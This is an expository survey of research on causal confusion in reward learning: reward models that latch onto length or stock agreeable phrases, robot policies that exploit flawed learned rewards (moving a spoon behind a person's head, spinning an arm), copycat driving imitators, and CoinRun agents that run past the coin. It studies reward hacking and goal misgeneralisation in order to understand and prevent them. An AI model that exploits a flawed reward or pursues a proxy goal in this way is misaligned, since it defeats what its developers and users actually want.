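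A better test of the same kind would not settle the matter. *Data-Driven Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Estimation of Causal Effects* (Entner, Hoyer and Spirtes, 2013) gives two rules for choosing what to adjust for and proves them sound and complete. The rules, as stated in *Empirically assessing the plausibility of unconfoundedness in observational studies* (2024), closely match Pearl and Verma's tests. The rule that establishes an effect also establishes that the context is a valid set to adjust for. In the length-only world the context is empty, so the effect is the plain difference between long and short answers, 30 points. *Local Learning for Covariate Selection in Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (2024) explains that the rule for no effect works even if the feature and the outcome share a hidden cause. This is why that rule succeeds in the care-only world.

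When neither rule applies, conditional independences cannot determine the effect. *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) extends this result to systems with feedback loops and explains that one model that fits the independences contains an effect, while another contains none. In the third of these worlds, the rival explanation is that length has no effect and the instruction led writers to add useful examples.

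A developer who can rule that out may treat the instruction as an instrument. Dividing the 8-point rise in high marks by the 40-point rise in long answers gives the true effect, 20 points. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) also proposes an instrument for reward learning, randomly assigned templates that constrain an answer's format but not its content. The templates are meant to estimate the effect of quality, but because they change only the format, they can measure only the effect of that surface feature.

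The other two verdicts also have conditions. An instruction to write at length might please readers by adding detail and annoy them by adding repetition. If the two effects cancelled, length would look spurious, and only the faithfulness assumption rules this out. A genuine verdict applies equally to anything that tracks length exactly, as with sneezing and an irritated nose. For example, if every extra hundred words brought one more useful point, the verdict would apply equally to the number of useful points.

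### Rewards without noise

Faithfulness is harder to defend when a program computes the reward, because the reward is then a deterministic function of the program's inputs, like the rain gauge's conversion from millimetres to inches. If a program awards two points for every test that a piece of code passes, the PC algorithm would draw no edge between the programmer's care and either the number of passes or the reward, though care correlates with both.

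This problem is smaller with human raters, because their moods and disagreements keep any feature from determining the rating exactly. With a computed reward, the analyst can leave out one of the two redundant variables, but has to know that they are redundant. An exact reward also helps the regression in the linear example. If quality is measured without error, two records are enough to determine both weights, as long as the quality and length in one are not the same multiple of those in the other.

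### Is it impossible to learn the true reward?

These examples suggest a general argument that a system cannot learn what people value from records of their judgements:

1. The system has only observational data.
2. Two reward functions agree on all of these data, and only one of them is true.
3. Nothing apart from the data favours the true one.
4. Therefore, the system has no basis for choosing the true one.

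The argument is valid. Any learning method receives the same data whichever reward function is true, so it must give the same answer in both cases (or the same odds, if it chooses at random) and cannot be reliably right in both. The second premise holds when quality always equals length, with $2C$ and $2L$ as the two functions. More records of the same kind would not help, and neither would testing the model on held-out records, because quality and length are equal there too. Tien and colleagues call it reward misidentification when a learned reward has a low test error but leads to poor true reward once a policy optimises it.

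How much the conclusion matters depends on how often the premises hold, and each of them can fail.

**Only observational data.** Fokoué argues that systems trained only on such data, among which he counts virtually all current language models, provably cannot work out the effects of interventions without further causal assumptions. The sneezing example showed why that qualification is essential. The description also fits preference data poorly. If software picks the answers and assigns them to raters at random, the dataset is already an experiment on whole texts, though not on each feature, because the features arrive in whatever combinations the writer or language model produced. A developer can change that by editing answers or randomising instructions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend such targeted interventions over changes to the model's architecture, which they think have inherent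 limits. The first premise therefore describes a choice about data collection, though reversing it is sometimes expensive.

In the linear example with exact measurement, two different reward functions cannot agree on every record. Care affects both features, but each also varies on its own, so only the weights 2 and 0 fit. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard perfect correlation between features as unrealistic in practice. If they are right, the usual problem is that there are too few informative records, not that identifying the reward is strictly impossible. They also point out that data from several environments can make the reward identifiable under weaker conditions than theirs.

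Noisy measurement is a stronger case for the premise, and it needs no perfect correlation. Suppose the true reward were

$$R = 1.2\,C^* + 0.4\,L + \varepsilon,$$

with $\varepsilon$ an independent normal variable of variance 2.4. Measured quality, length and reward would then have exactly the same joint distribution as when $R = 2C$. In one case length has no effect, and in the other each unit is worth 0.4. No quantity of these records can tell the two apart. A second, independent measurement of quality could help, as could knowing the size of the measurement error.

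**Nothing else favours the true function.** A simple preference built into the training method may favour the wrong function. Length is easier to compute than quality, and a preference for small weights splits the credit evenly between them. But developers usually know enough about the subject to be fairly sure, for example, that repeating a paragraph does not improve an answer. They can use this knowledge by adding training examples that reflect it or by removing length from the model's inputs, though removing length would be a mistake if it does matter on some prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters to explain their choices. A rater might write that an answer was clear but would have been better at half the length, which separates clarity from length even though the answer was both clear and long.

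## Reward models trained on human preferences

It is hard to check whether a reward model has learned the true reward when that reward exists only in people's judgements. Researchers can instead write a reward function themselves, use it to label pairs of behaviours, and train a model only on those labels. They then know what the model should have learned. Tien and colleagues used this approach in what they describe as the first systematic study of causal confusion in reward learning. A system is causally confused when it relies on a correlate of the right outcome instead of its cause.

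### What preference labels determine

Tien and colleagues, like most developers of reward models, used the formula from the first section, which is known as the Bradley–Terry model. For a robot, the things compared are trajectories. A trajectory $\tau$ is a sequence of states $s$ and actions $a$, and its reward $r(\tau)$ is the sum of the rewards $r(s,a)$ at each step. If $\tau_w$ is the preferred trajectory in a pair and $\tau_l$ is the other, training looks for the reward function that maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices:

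$$\prod_{\text{pairs}} \frac{e^{r(\tau_w)}}{e^{r(\tau_w)} + e^{r(\tau_l)}}$$

A difference of 1 between the two rewards means a 73% chance of choosing the better trajectory, and a difference of 3 means 95%. The likelihood does not directly constrain the reward of behaviour unlike any in the recorded pairs.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar derive what such choices reveal about causes. Suppose that raters receive a prompt $x$ with answers $y$ and $y'$, and that a share $p$ of them choose $y$. Under the three assumptions described earlier, $p$ is also the share of all raters who would choose $y$ if they received this combination, so

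$$r(x,y) - r(x,y') = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When the developer has to estimate preferences separately for groups such as medical experts, each group must have some chance of receiving every combination.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also cite a result that fitting one reward function to people who disagree amounts to a Borda count, which ranks each answer by how often it beats the alternatives. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Most raters prefer A. But if the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70% (40% against A and all of them against C), so the reward model scores B highest. Without C in the data, it would score A highest.

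### Accurate reward models and failed policies

Tien and colleagues simulated three robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, they took a policy trained on the true reward and varied how often it acted at random, from never to always. They collected 324 trajectories, from expert to useless, and used the true reward to label which trajectory was preferred in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. They then trained a small neural network on these labels and trained a new policy to maximise the network's output.

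| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward function scored the new policy higher than the policy trained on the true reward (277 against 124 in Feeding), so these failures were not due to poor optimisation.

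The number of pairs overstates how much information the labels contained. Error-free labels on all pairs of 324 trajectories amount to a single ranking, so most of the labels can be inferred from the others. The test pairs came from 60 further trajectories produced in the same way, so test accuracy could not reveal errors about behaviour absent from both sets. More data helped only in some tasks. As the number of pairs rose from 780 to 52,326, success rose from 6% to 60% in Feeding, but only from 0% to 1% in Itch Scratching.

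Raters could not have introduced confounding, because a formula produced the labels. The data lacked coverage, the third of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's assumptions.

### A signed distance and a spinning arm

In Feeding, the true reward falls as the spoon gets further from the mouth in any direction. The network received the signed difference $d$ between the positions of spoon and mouth. Nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, where $d$ is negative and therefore

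$$-|d| = d.$$

A reward that increases with $d$ fits such data as well as one that decreases with distance from the mouth. The two differ only behind the mouth, where $d$ is positive. At $d = 5$, for example, the correct term is −5 and the learned one is +5. The new policy therefore moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it.

The spoon's position does cause the reward, but the network used it incorrectly, so removing irrelevant inputs did not help in the Feeding task.

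Tien and colleagues traced such errors with saliency maps, which show how much a slight change in each input at each step of a trajectory would change the predicted reward. In Feeding, the effect of $d$ on a correct reward would switch from positive to negative as the spoon passed the mouth, but on the map for the learned reward it stayed positive almost throughout.

In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort the joints exert. The map showed that the network also slightly rewarded how fast the joints turned, which correlated slightly with reward in the training data. This small weight had a large effect because the new policy folded the arm and spun it far faster than in training, much as padding an answer exploits a small weight on length. The map also showed that the network wrongly rewarded a growing offset from the target along one axis and effort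 by one of the joints.

### Distractors, noise and missing causes

The Reacher network also received irrelevant inputs such as the joint angles. Performance got worse almost linearly as the number of these distractors grew. Removing them also raised test accuracy slightly, so the data contained some evidence that they were irrelevant. But across the experiments, accuracy predicted performance poorly.

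Labelling errors made this worse. Tien and colleagues simulated raters who chose according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, gave less weight to earlier events, skipped pairs in which both trajectories were bad, or mislabelled 10% of pairs. Test accuracy stayed high while the policies' performance fell sharply. One model with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced a worse policy than another with 98.5%.

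A separate measure of the distance between reward functions suggests why. On the Feeding training data, a network trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward than one trained on perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). On the states the new policies visited, where there were no training data to correct its errors, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130).

Hiding a cause of the reward was more harmful. In another Feeding experiment, a reward network that could observe the food led to 97% success, and one that could not led to 4%. The 97% is well above the 60% in the main experiment, so the two set-ups evidently differed. The network that could not observe the food gave too much weight to the spoon's position and some weight to an irrelevant joint angle. The robot trained with it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99%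 of the time without observing the food, so the missing information mattered for learning the reward but not for performing the task.

In Itch Scratching, the network failed even with more data, greater capacity, perfect labels, no distractors and every relevant input. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact, and does not press too hard. Adding an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred greatly improved performance. The researchers suspect that the network had learned simpler correlations that held throughout each trajectory.

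A reward model can avoid causal confusion. In a running task called HalfCheetah, the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs. The network scored the good and bad policies about equally when trained on 7,140 preference pairs, but scored the good one higher when trained on 52,326.

Since the reward model's errors appear outside its training data, one could penalise the policy for moving away from that data. Tien and colleagues tried penalties of four strengths, using a second network to estimate how far the policy had moved. Performance did not improve, apparently because the policy exploited errors in the second network too. Such a penalty also adds no information about which inputs cause the reward.

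### Length and agreement in language models

A language model's reward model takes the whole text as input, so developers can't remove length the way Tien and colleagues removed joint angles. Reward models can learn to favour either longer or shorter answers. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, reward models ranked 50 answers to each prompt. Shorter answers moved up the ranking as the researchers strengthened a penalty on dependence on length, which suggests that the unpenalised model had favoured long ones. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in mathematics, where an ordinary reward model and two improved ones tended to score longer solutions lower.

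Length may not entirely explain the result on mathematical problems. Yang and colleagues averaged scores over solutions to different problems, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions. Bradley–Terry training does not determine how scores compare between prompts, so a model could give lower scores on hard problems without penalising longer solutions to any given problem.

Researchers have measured agreement with the user mainly by deliberately adding it to the training data. *Beyond Reward Hacking* used questions in which the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. The phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20%. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, the model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of test prompts. Because the user's suggestion was always correct,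 the experiment measures reliance on a stock phrase but doesn't test willingness to endorse a user's mistakes.

Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, the phrase appeared in 30% of each. An ordinary reward model chose the better answer in 59.2% of test pairs, compared with 70.6% when trained and tested without the phrase.

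These experiments show that reward models readily learn spurious correlates, but they don't measure how strong such correlates are in ordinary preference data. *Beyond Reward Hacking* suggests that raters may unintentionally favour answers that flatter them. If they do, flattery is a cause of their ratings, not a spurious correlate.

High accuracy in a reward model can be as misleading for language models as it was for robots. On Yang and colleagues' main mathematics tests, an ordinary reward model chose the better solution 67.9% of the time, and another, InfoRM, did so 66.1% of the time. The language model gave the right final answer to 66.9% of problems before reinforcement learning, 67.8% after training with the ordinary reward model, and 48.0% after training with InfoRM.

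### Penalising dependence on a named feature

One remedy is to tell the training procedure which feature should not matter. The method in *Beyond Reward Hacking* sorts answers into groups by that feature, such as ranges of length, and minimises

$$-\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \frac{e^{r(y_w)}}{e^{r(y_w)} + e^{r(y_l)}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}).$$

The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. In the second, $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in group $m$, MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how much two distributions differ, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A conditional version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers.

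In the experiment with "Yes, you are right.", the share of prompts on which every answer contained the phrase fell from 93% to 63% with the unconditional penalty and to 20% with the conditional one. The way the phrase entered the data probably explains the difference. Among preferred answers, the phrase was unrelated to content, so a score based only on content satisfies the conditional penalty. Over all answers, the same score correlates with the phrase, because preferred answers are better and usually contain it, so the unconditional penalty penalizes the correct reward function.

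The conditional penalty is not always better than the unconditional one. In another test, the researchers selected reviews so that all the positive ones mentioned a particular concept, such as food or music, and trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative. On restaurant reviews, the conditional penalty nearly eliminated the bias caused by mentions of price and raised accuracy. On film reviews, it reduced accuracy from about 74% to about 59%, while the unconditional penalty raised it to about 88%.

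The method thus requires the developer to know which feature is spurious and, ideally, how it became associated with the preferences. If the feature matters, the penalty removes credit that answers deserve. Even if the feature is spurious, a score that is statistically independent of it may change when someone edits the feature, as $2C - L$ did in the linear example of the previous section.

### Rewriting answers one attribute at a time

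Developers may not know every spurious feature in advance. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, instead ask a language model to list the attributes that should matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance. Their method, Crome, assumes that the true reward depends only on the question and these attributes. It adds two kinds of training pair to the original data:

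- The language model improves or worsens one attribute of an answer and tries to leave the rest unchanged. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
- Crome attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answers the question, so the reward model should learn to ignore their remaining differences, such as length and style.

The second kind of pair compensates for imperfect rewriting. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, and the reward model could learn to reward length. When the same two versions appear as a tie under an unrelated question, length no longer predicts the label. Crome also discards new pairs that an ordinary reward model already judges correctly and confidently.

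Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, by up to 5.4%, although they also give 4.5% in their introduction. The largest gains were 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning.

Crome's new training pairs depend on another language model's judgment of what makes an answer good. If that model omits an attribute or equates thoroughness with length, the pairs teach the reward model the same mistake. The tie labels can also be wrong, because dangerous instructions are worse than harmless text even when neither answers the question. A reward model could also satisfy all the ties by ignoring length in irrelevant answers while still rewarding it in relevant ones. The accuracy gains do not rule this out.

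### Separating causes from other features inside the model

CausalRM, the method proposed by Yang and colleagues, requires no list of causes or spurious features. It splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from the first part alone. Training has four further aims:

- The first part should contain little information beyond what it needs to predict preferences.
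- The second part should also stay close to a fixed simple distribution.
- The two parts together should be enough to reconstruct the original representation.
- A second predictor, which tries to infer preferences from the second part, should fail.

On pairs like those used in training, CausalRM was right 70.1% of the time in mathematics and 72.3% in dialogue, compared with 67.9% and 70.6% for an ordinary reward model. Policies trained on CausalRM answered 74.0% of mathematics problems correctly, compared with 67.8% for policies trained on the ordinary model. When Yang and colleagues inserted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", CausalRM's accuracy in dialogue fell by 1.7 points and the ordinary model's fell by 11.4.

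However, the objective does not identify which features are spurious. If length predicts preferences without causing them, the second predictor can still use it, so training tends to remove length from the second part. Reconstruction still requires length, which favours storing it in the first part, where it can affect the reward. Only the pressure to keep the first part small counteracts this. That pressure may account for much of the benefit, since InfoRM, which also applies it but does not split the representation, lost only 4.0 points in the same test.

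The method therefore adds the assumption that the causes of preference take little information to represent. Where this assumption is wrong, the method may favour a correlate, such as length, over a cause, such as accuracy, which is much harder to represent. The results are encouraging, but they do not show that the first part contains only causes.

### Asking raters for reasons

Raters often know why they chose an answer. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCouPLe, a method that uses these reasons. In the paper's main example, a robot must handle the larger of two cubes. If the larger cube is always red during training, an ordinary reward model can get every comparison right by favouring red. A rater can resolve this ambiguity between size and colour by adding "because the cube is larger".

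A language model turns the reason into a vector $q$, and a trainable network turns the trajectory into a vector $v$. ReCouPLe splits $v$ into a part that points along $q$ and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$v_{\parallel} = \frac{v \cdot q}{\lVert q \rVert^2}\,q, \qquad v_{\perp} = v - v_{\parallel}.$$

The reward is the product of $v$ and a vector for the task description, so it also splits into two parts. Training requires the part along $q$ to account for the rater's choice. A strict version also pushes the other part to be equal for both trajectories. A looser version requires only that the part along $q$ account for more of the difference.

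Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours of the cubes. The table gives the reward models' accuracy on the task of picking up the larger cube.

| Input and training tasks | Ordinary model, one task | Ordinary model, all tasks | Strict ReCouPLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions and sizes, two tasks | 54% | 60% | 82% |
| Images, two tasks | 17% | 17% | 71% |
| Images, four tasks | 17% | 53% | 96% |

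An accuracy of 17% is far below chance, so the ordinary model must have relied heavily on colour. Training on four tasks helped by itself, since the larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two. Reasons did not always help. With four tasks and no images, strict ReCouPLe was right 86% of the time when the robot had to pull the cube, compared with 91% for the ordinary model.

Raters don't need to explain every choice. When they gave reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, accuracy in the first row of the table was still 78%. Doubling the number of pairs to 2,000 per task raised accuracy to 91%, while ordinary models improved only slightly.

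All these reasons were synthetic, and in the cube tasks they always named the true cause. Human raters may misremember why they chose something, or give a reason that sounds respectable. If a rater wrote "because it is red", the strict version would train the model to explain the choice by colour and discourage it from using size. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes reliable reasons and that they tested it only in simulation.

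### Choosing which pairs to label

Developers can also collect more informative comparisons. One labelled comparison of a large blue cube with a small red one would distinguish size from colour, but another thousand comparisons of large red cubes with small blue ones would not. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) describes a method that searches a fixed collection of trajectories for the pairs whose labels should most reduce uncertainty about the reward.

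Chen, Toyer and Shkurti apply this idea to causal confusion in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024). Their method, IMPEC, combines the model's uncertainty with the transitivity of preferences (if a rater prefers A to B and B to C, the rater should prefer A to C). They report decent results on small simulated tasks that they built with different sources of confusion.

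The added information is labels on cases where plausible reward functions disagree. A fixed collection may contain no such cases, for example if no trajectory takes the spoon behind the person's head. The model may also be confidently wrong, and then selecting pairs by its uncertainty will miss the ones that would correct it. Using transitivity to infer more preferences can spread a mistaken label to other pairs. Group preferences can also violate transitivity even when each rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank three answers A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

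A developer can add missing cases to the collection by labelling the new policy's behaviour. Tien and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original trajectories, and continued training both the reward network and the policy. The reward network's test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

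## Imitators and agents that can experiment

A policy trained by imitation needs no reward model, but it may rely on features that accompanied the expert's choices without causing them. A reinforcement learner takes its own actions, so it can in principle test which features cause reward, but only if its training allows those features to vary separately.

### Why more input can make a driving policy worse

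*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a neural network that learns to drive by predicting a human driver's actions from images. One version receives the full images, which include a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Another receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

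Suppose the driver brakes for pedestrians in one stretch of 20 video frames out of every 200, and a light in each frame shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on gets two frames in 200 wrong, the first of the stretch and the first after it. At 99% accuracy, it appears better than a policy that correctly recognises pedestrians in 97% of frames. But when the policy drives the car, its own actions control the light. The brake is off at the start, so the light stays off and the car never brakes.

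The previous situation and action are confounders, because they affect both the light and what the driver has to do next. The correlation persists as long as the expert is driving, so testing the policy on more recordings of the expert cannot expose the error. The light adds information only because the network recognises pedestrians imperfectly, just as length added information for a reward model that measured quality with error.

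De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simple control tasks, including a simulated one-legged robot and the video game Pong, by adding the expert's previous action to the policy's inputs. Policies with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as policies without it, and some never did. In Pong, the extra input made the policy better at predicting the expert's moves but worse at playing.

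They also cite results by Wang and others from a near-photorealistic driving game, in which two networks were identical except that one received a history of the car's positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision figures are imprecise (±5.7 and ±2.6), but the other results are consistent with them. De Haan and colleagues regard the results as strong evidence of causal confusion, although Wang's experiment was not designed to show which inputs the network relied on.

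### Repairing the policy with a few interventions

If the policy has $n$ separate inputs, and each either influences the expert or does not, there are $2^n$ possible graphs. De Haan and colleagues train one network to cover them all. During training they hide a random subset of the inputs and tell the network which ones are missing, so it can later act on any subset. They then choose a subset in one of two ways:

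- **Running policies.** They let the network act on different subsets and record the total reward from each run.
- **Asking the expert.** They collect situations in which the subsets lead to the most different actions, and ask the expert what to do in those.

In the braking example, the most useful question is what to do when a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off, which happens in only one recorded frame in 200. The method estimates a separate weight for each input from the results so far. This avoids trying every subset of inputs, but it assumes that their contributions are roughly additive.

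On the two tasks with few inputs, running policies closed most of the performance gap within tens of episodes and identified the true causes. A rival method, which trains a policy until its behaviour resembles the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes on the robot task. Asking the expert also worked on both tasks. The standard method, which repeatedly asks an expert about the situations a policy gets into, needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on one task and tens of thousands on the other.

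On the video games, running policies helped but asking the expert did not, perhaps because agreement with an expert is an imperfect guide to reward. The method also needs inputs that represent causes and correlates separately. When the researchers mixed three inputs together, the final reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Running a policy that may ignore pedestrians is also acceptable only in a simulator.

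Other methods replace these experiments with different information. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the misleading correlate is the previous action, and can therefore correct for it using recordings alone. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the system's starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert, though it may not hide every input that has no influence.

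### When the expert sees more than the learner

An imitator can also fail because it lacks information that the expert used. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) consider drone recordings of highways, which show the positions and speeds of cars but not the tail lights that drivers respond to.

In their simplified version, the position $Z$ and the tail light $L$ each take two values, and all four combinations are equally common. The right action is to accelerate when $Z$ and $L$ match and not otherwise, and the expert always does this. In the recordings, the expert accelerates half the time whatever the value of $Z$, so an imitator that sees only $Z$ accelerates at random. It is right half the time, which is the best any policy based on $Z$ alone can do.

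Zhang and colleagues call an expert's performance imitable if the observed data determine a policy that matches it in every model with the given graph. Let $X$ be the action and $Y$ the reward, which the learner never observes. They prove that performance is imitable exactly when the learner's inputs include a set $S$, possibly empty, such that

$$(Y \perp X \mid S) \text{ in } G_{\underline{X}}.$$

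As in the do-calculus, $G_{\underline{X}}$ is the graph without the arrows out of $X$, so the condition means that $S$ blocks every back-door path between action and reward. The learner should then choose each action as often as the expert did for the same values of $S$. This works because, given $S$, the expert's choice carries no information about anything else that affects the reward.

Ordinary imitation is therefore safe if the learner sees all the direct causes of the expert's action and no hidden variable affects both the action and something else in the graph. It is also safe if the tail light influences the driver but not the reward, because conditioning on $Z$ then blocks every back-door path.

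The condition also implies that a learner should sometimes ignore an input. Suppose a driver moves left whenever the satnav gives that instruction. A chime sounds if the satnav gives the instruction or if there is a car in the left lane, and the driver ignores the chime. The instruction and the car each occur half the time, independently of each other, and the recordings contain only the chime and the driver's moves. The driver cuts in front of another car a quarter of the time, and so does an imitator that ignores the chime and moves left at random half the time. But an imitator that copies how often the driver moves left with and without the chime cuts in front of another car a third of the time, however many recordings it learns from. The chime is a collider, because both the instruction and the car cause it, so an imitator that conditions on it moves left more often when the left lane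 is more likely to be occupied.

Imitating an expert is a different problem from computing an effect. In the graph $X \to W \to Y$ with a hidden common cause of $X$ and $Y$, the front-door formula gives the effect of $X$ when $Y$ is recorded, but an imitator can still do worse than the expert. Suppose the hidden cause is a fair coin flip, the expert sets $X$ to match it, $W$ copies $X$, and the reward $Y$ is 1 when $W$ matches the coin. The expert always succeeds, while a learner who cannot see the coin succeeds only half the time.

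When the condition fails, every imitator fails in some model with the graph, but the actual system may not be such a model. Zhang and colleagues show that details of the observed distribution sometimes make imitation possible even then. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for tasks with several decisions in a row. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) considers independences that hold only in some circumstances.

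### An agent that ran past the coin

Reinforcement learners receive rewards for their own actions, so they do not need to infer what an expert was responding to. But they can still confuse the cause of the reward with something that accompanies it. CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they placed the coin at random, the agents still avoided obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents kept their skills in the new levels but pursued the wrong goal.

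Unlike the robots trained on learned rewards, these agents had a correct reward function. The trouble was that another function, with 10 points for reaching the end of the level, would have given the same reward in every training episode. Let $R(\tau)$ and $R'(\tau)$ be the rewards that the two functions give to a trajectory $\tau$. An agent's experience can tell them apart only if it includes some $\tau$ with

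$$R(\tau) \neq R'(\tau).$$

The training levels allowed no such trajectory, because the agent could change its own position but not the distance between the coin and the wall. No amount of exploration would have helped. Such trajectories exist in other tasks, but an agent that already earns the full reward by a familiar route may never try them.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved behaviour in the test levels, and randomizing more levels helped further. At 2%, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.2 points per level on average, but reaching the end no longer guarantees the reward in the randomized levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level also learned to collect coins elsewhere.

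Weakening the correlation does not always work so quickly. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese appeared at random within an area in the upper right corner, agents kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large. In another game, agents got points for opening chests, each of which required a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and the ratio was reversed in the test. The agents had learned a strategy that suited a shortage of keys, so they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though half of the keys were useless. Removing spurious features would not have prevented this error, because keys are a genuine cause of reward in this game.

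When the training data fit several goals, the learning method's tendencies determine which one the agent learns. Agents trained to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Parts of the same agent can also learn different goals. The agent trained on CoinRun had a critic, which estimates future reward, and an actor, which chooses actions. The critic gave high values to positions at the end wall, whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

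*CoinRun* (2023) reports that another agent generalised correctly after further training, without reward information, in levels where the coin had been moved. The agent could learn from these levels that the coin and the end of the level are separate, but not which of them earns points. Its preference for the coin must therefore have come from elsewhere, such as the design of the method.

### Learning to experiment from recordings

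If training cannot include the decisive experiment, a developer might train an agent to run it later. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, show that agents can learn to do this by imitating recordings of an expert, provided the recordings show the expert experimenting. Such recordings are experimental data even though the learner takes no part in the experiments, just as experimental results in a scientific paper are still experimental data for someone who only reads them.

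In the first task, each episode has a new causal graph over five variables, A to E. The expert sets each variable in turn and observes what changes, then receives an instruction to maximize one variable and chooses the best intervention. An agent learned to predict the expert's actions in graphs where D never affected E, though the two could correlate. In the test graphs, the strongest influence on E came through D. The agent ran its own experiments and obtained close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched the choices of rules based on correlations, or of simple rules such as repeating the experiment that had given the highest value.

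Imitation succeeds here, unlike in the driving example, partly because the agent's memory contains all the results that the expert's choice depends on, which meets Zhang and colleagues' condition. The graphs also vary, so no single choice is right in every episode, and the agent has to use the experimental results to predict the expert's choice. In a harder version with ten variables, of which only five mattered in any episode, agents learned to experiment on just the relevant ones, including when that combination of variables was absent from the training data.

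Explanations can supply information that the recordings lack. In another task, the rewarded object differed from all the others in colour, shape and texture, so the data could not show which property mattered. The agents also learned to predict explanations that mentioned one of the three properties. Lampinen and colleagues then tested them on scenes in which one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained on explanations about shape tended to choose the object with the unique shape, and the same held for colour and texture. As with raters' reasons, the method depends on the explanations being right.

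The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples of experiments in which the property that mattered was always one of the same two, then a new case in which a third property mattered. The model could handle the new case only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

Pearl has argued that a system which only optimises some property of observed data can learn only associations. Lampinen and colleagues reply that the data may include other people's interventions, as many texts do, and that a system can learn from them how to intervene. They do not claim that passive training is as effective as active training, and their causal graphs were small and acyclic. An agent that learns this way must also be able to experiment safely when it encounters a new system.

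### What low regret under many changes requires

Sometimes an agent has to respond to a change without time to experiment. A doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a new treatment needs to know in advance how treatments, diseases and symptoms affect one another. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent that copes well with enough changes of this kind must have learned an approximate causal model. An agent's regret is the difference between its expected payoff and the best possible one. The theorem assumes that

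- the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff, as when it makes a prediction;
- some change to the environment would change the best decision;
- the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ after every local intervention on the environment and every random mixture of such interventions, including those on variables it cannot see.

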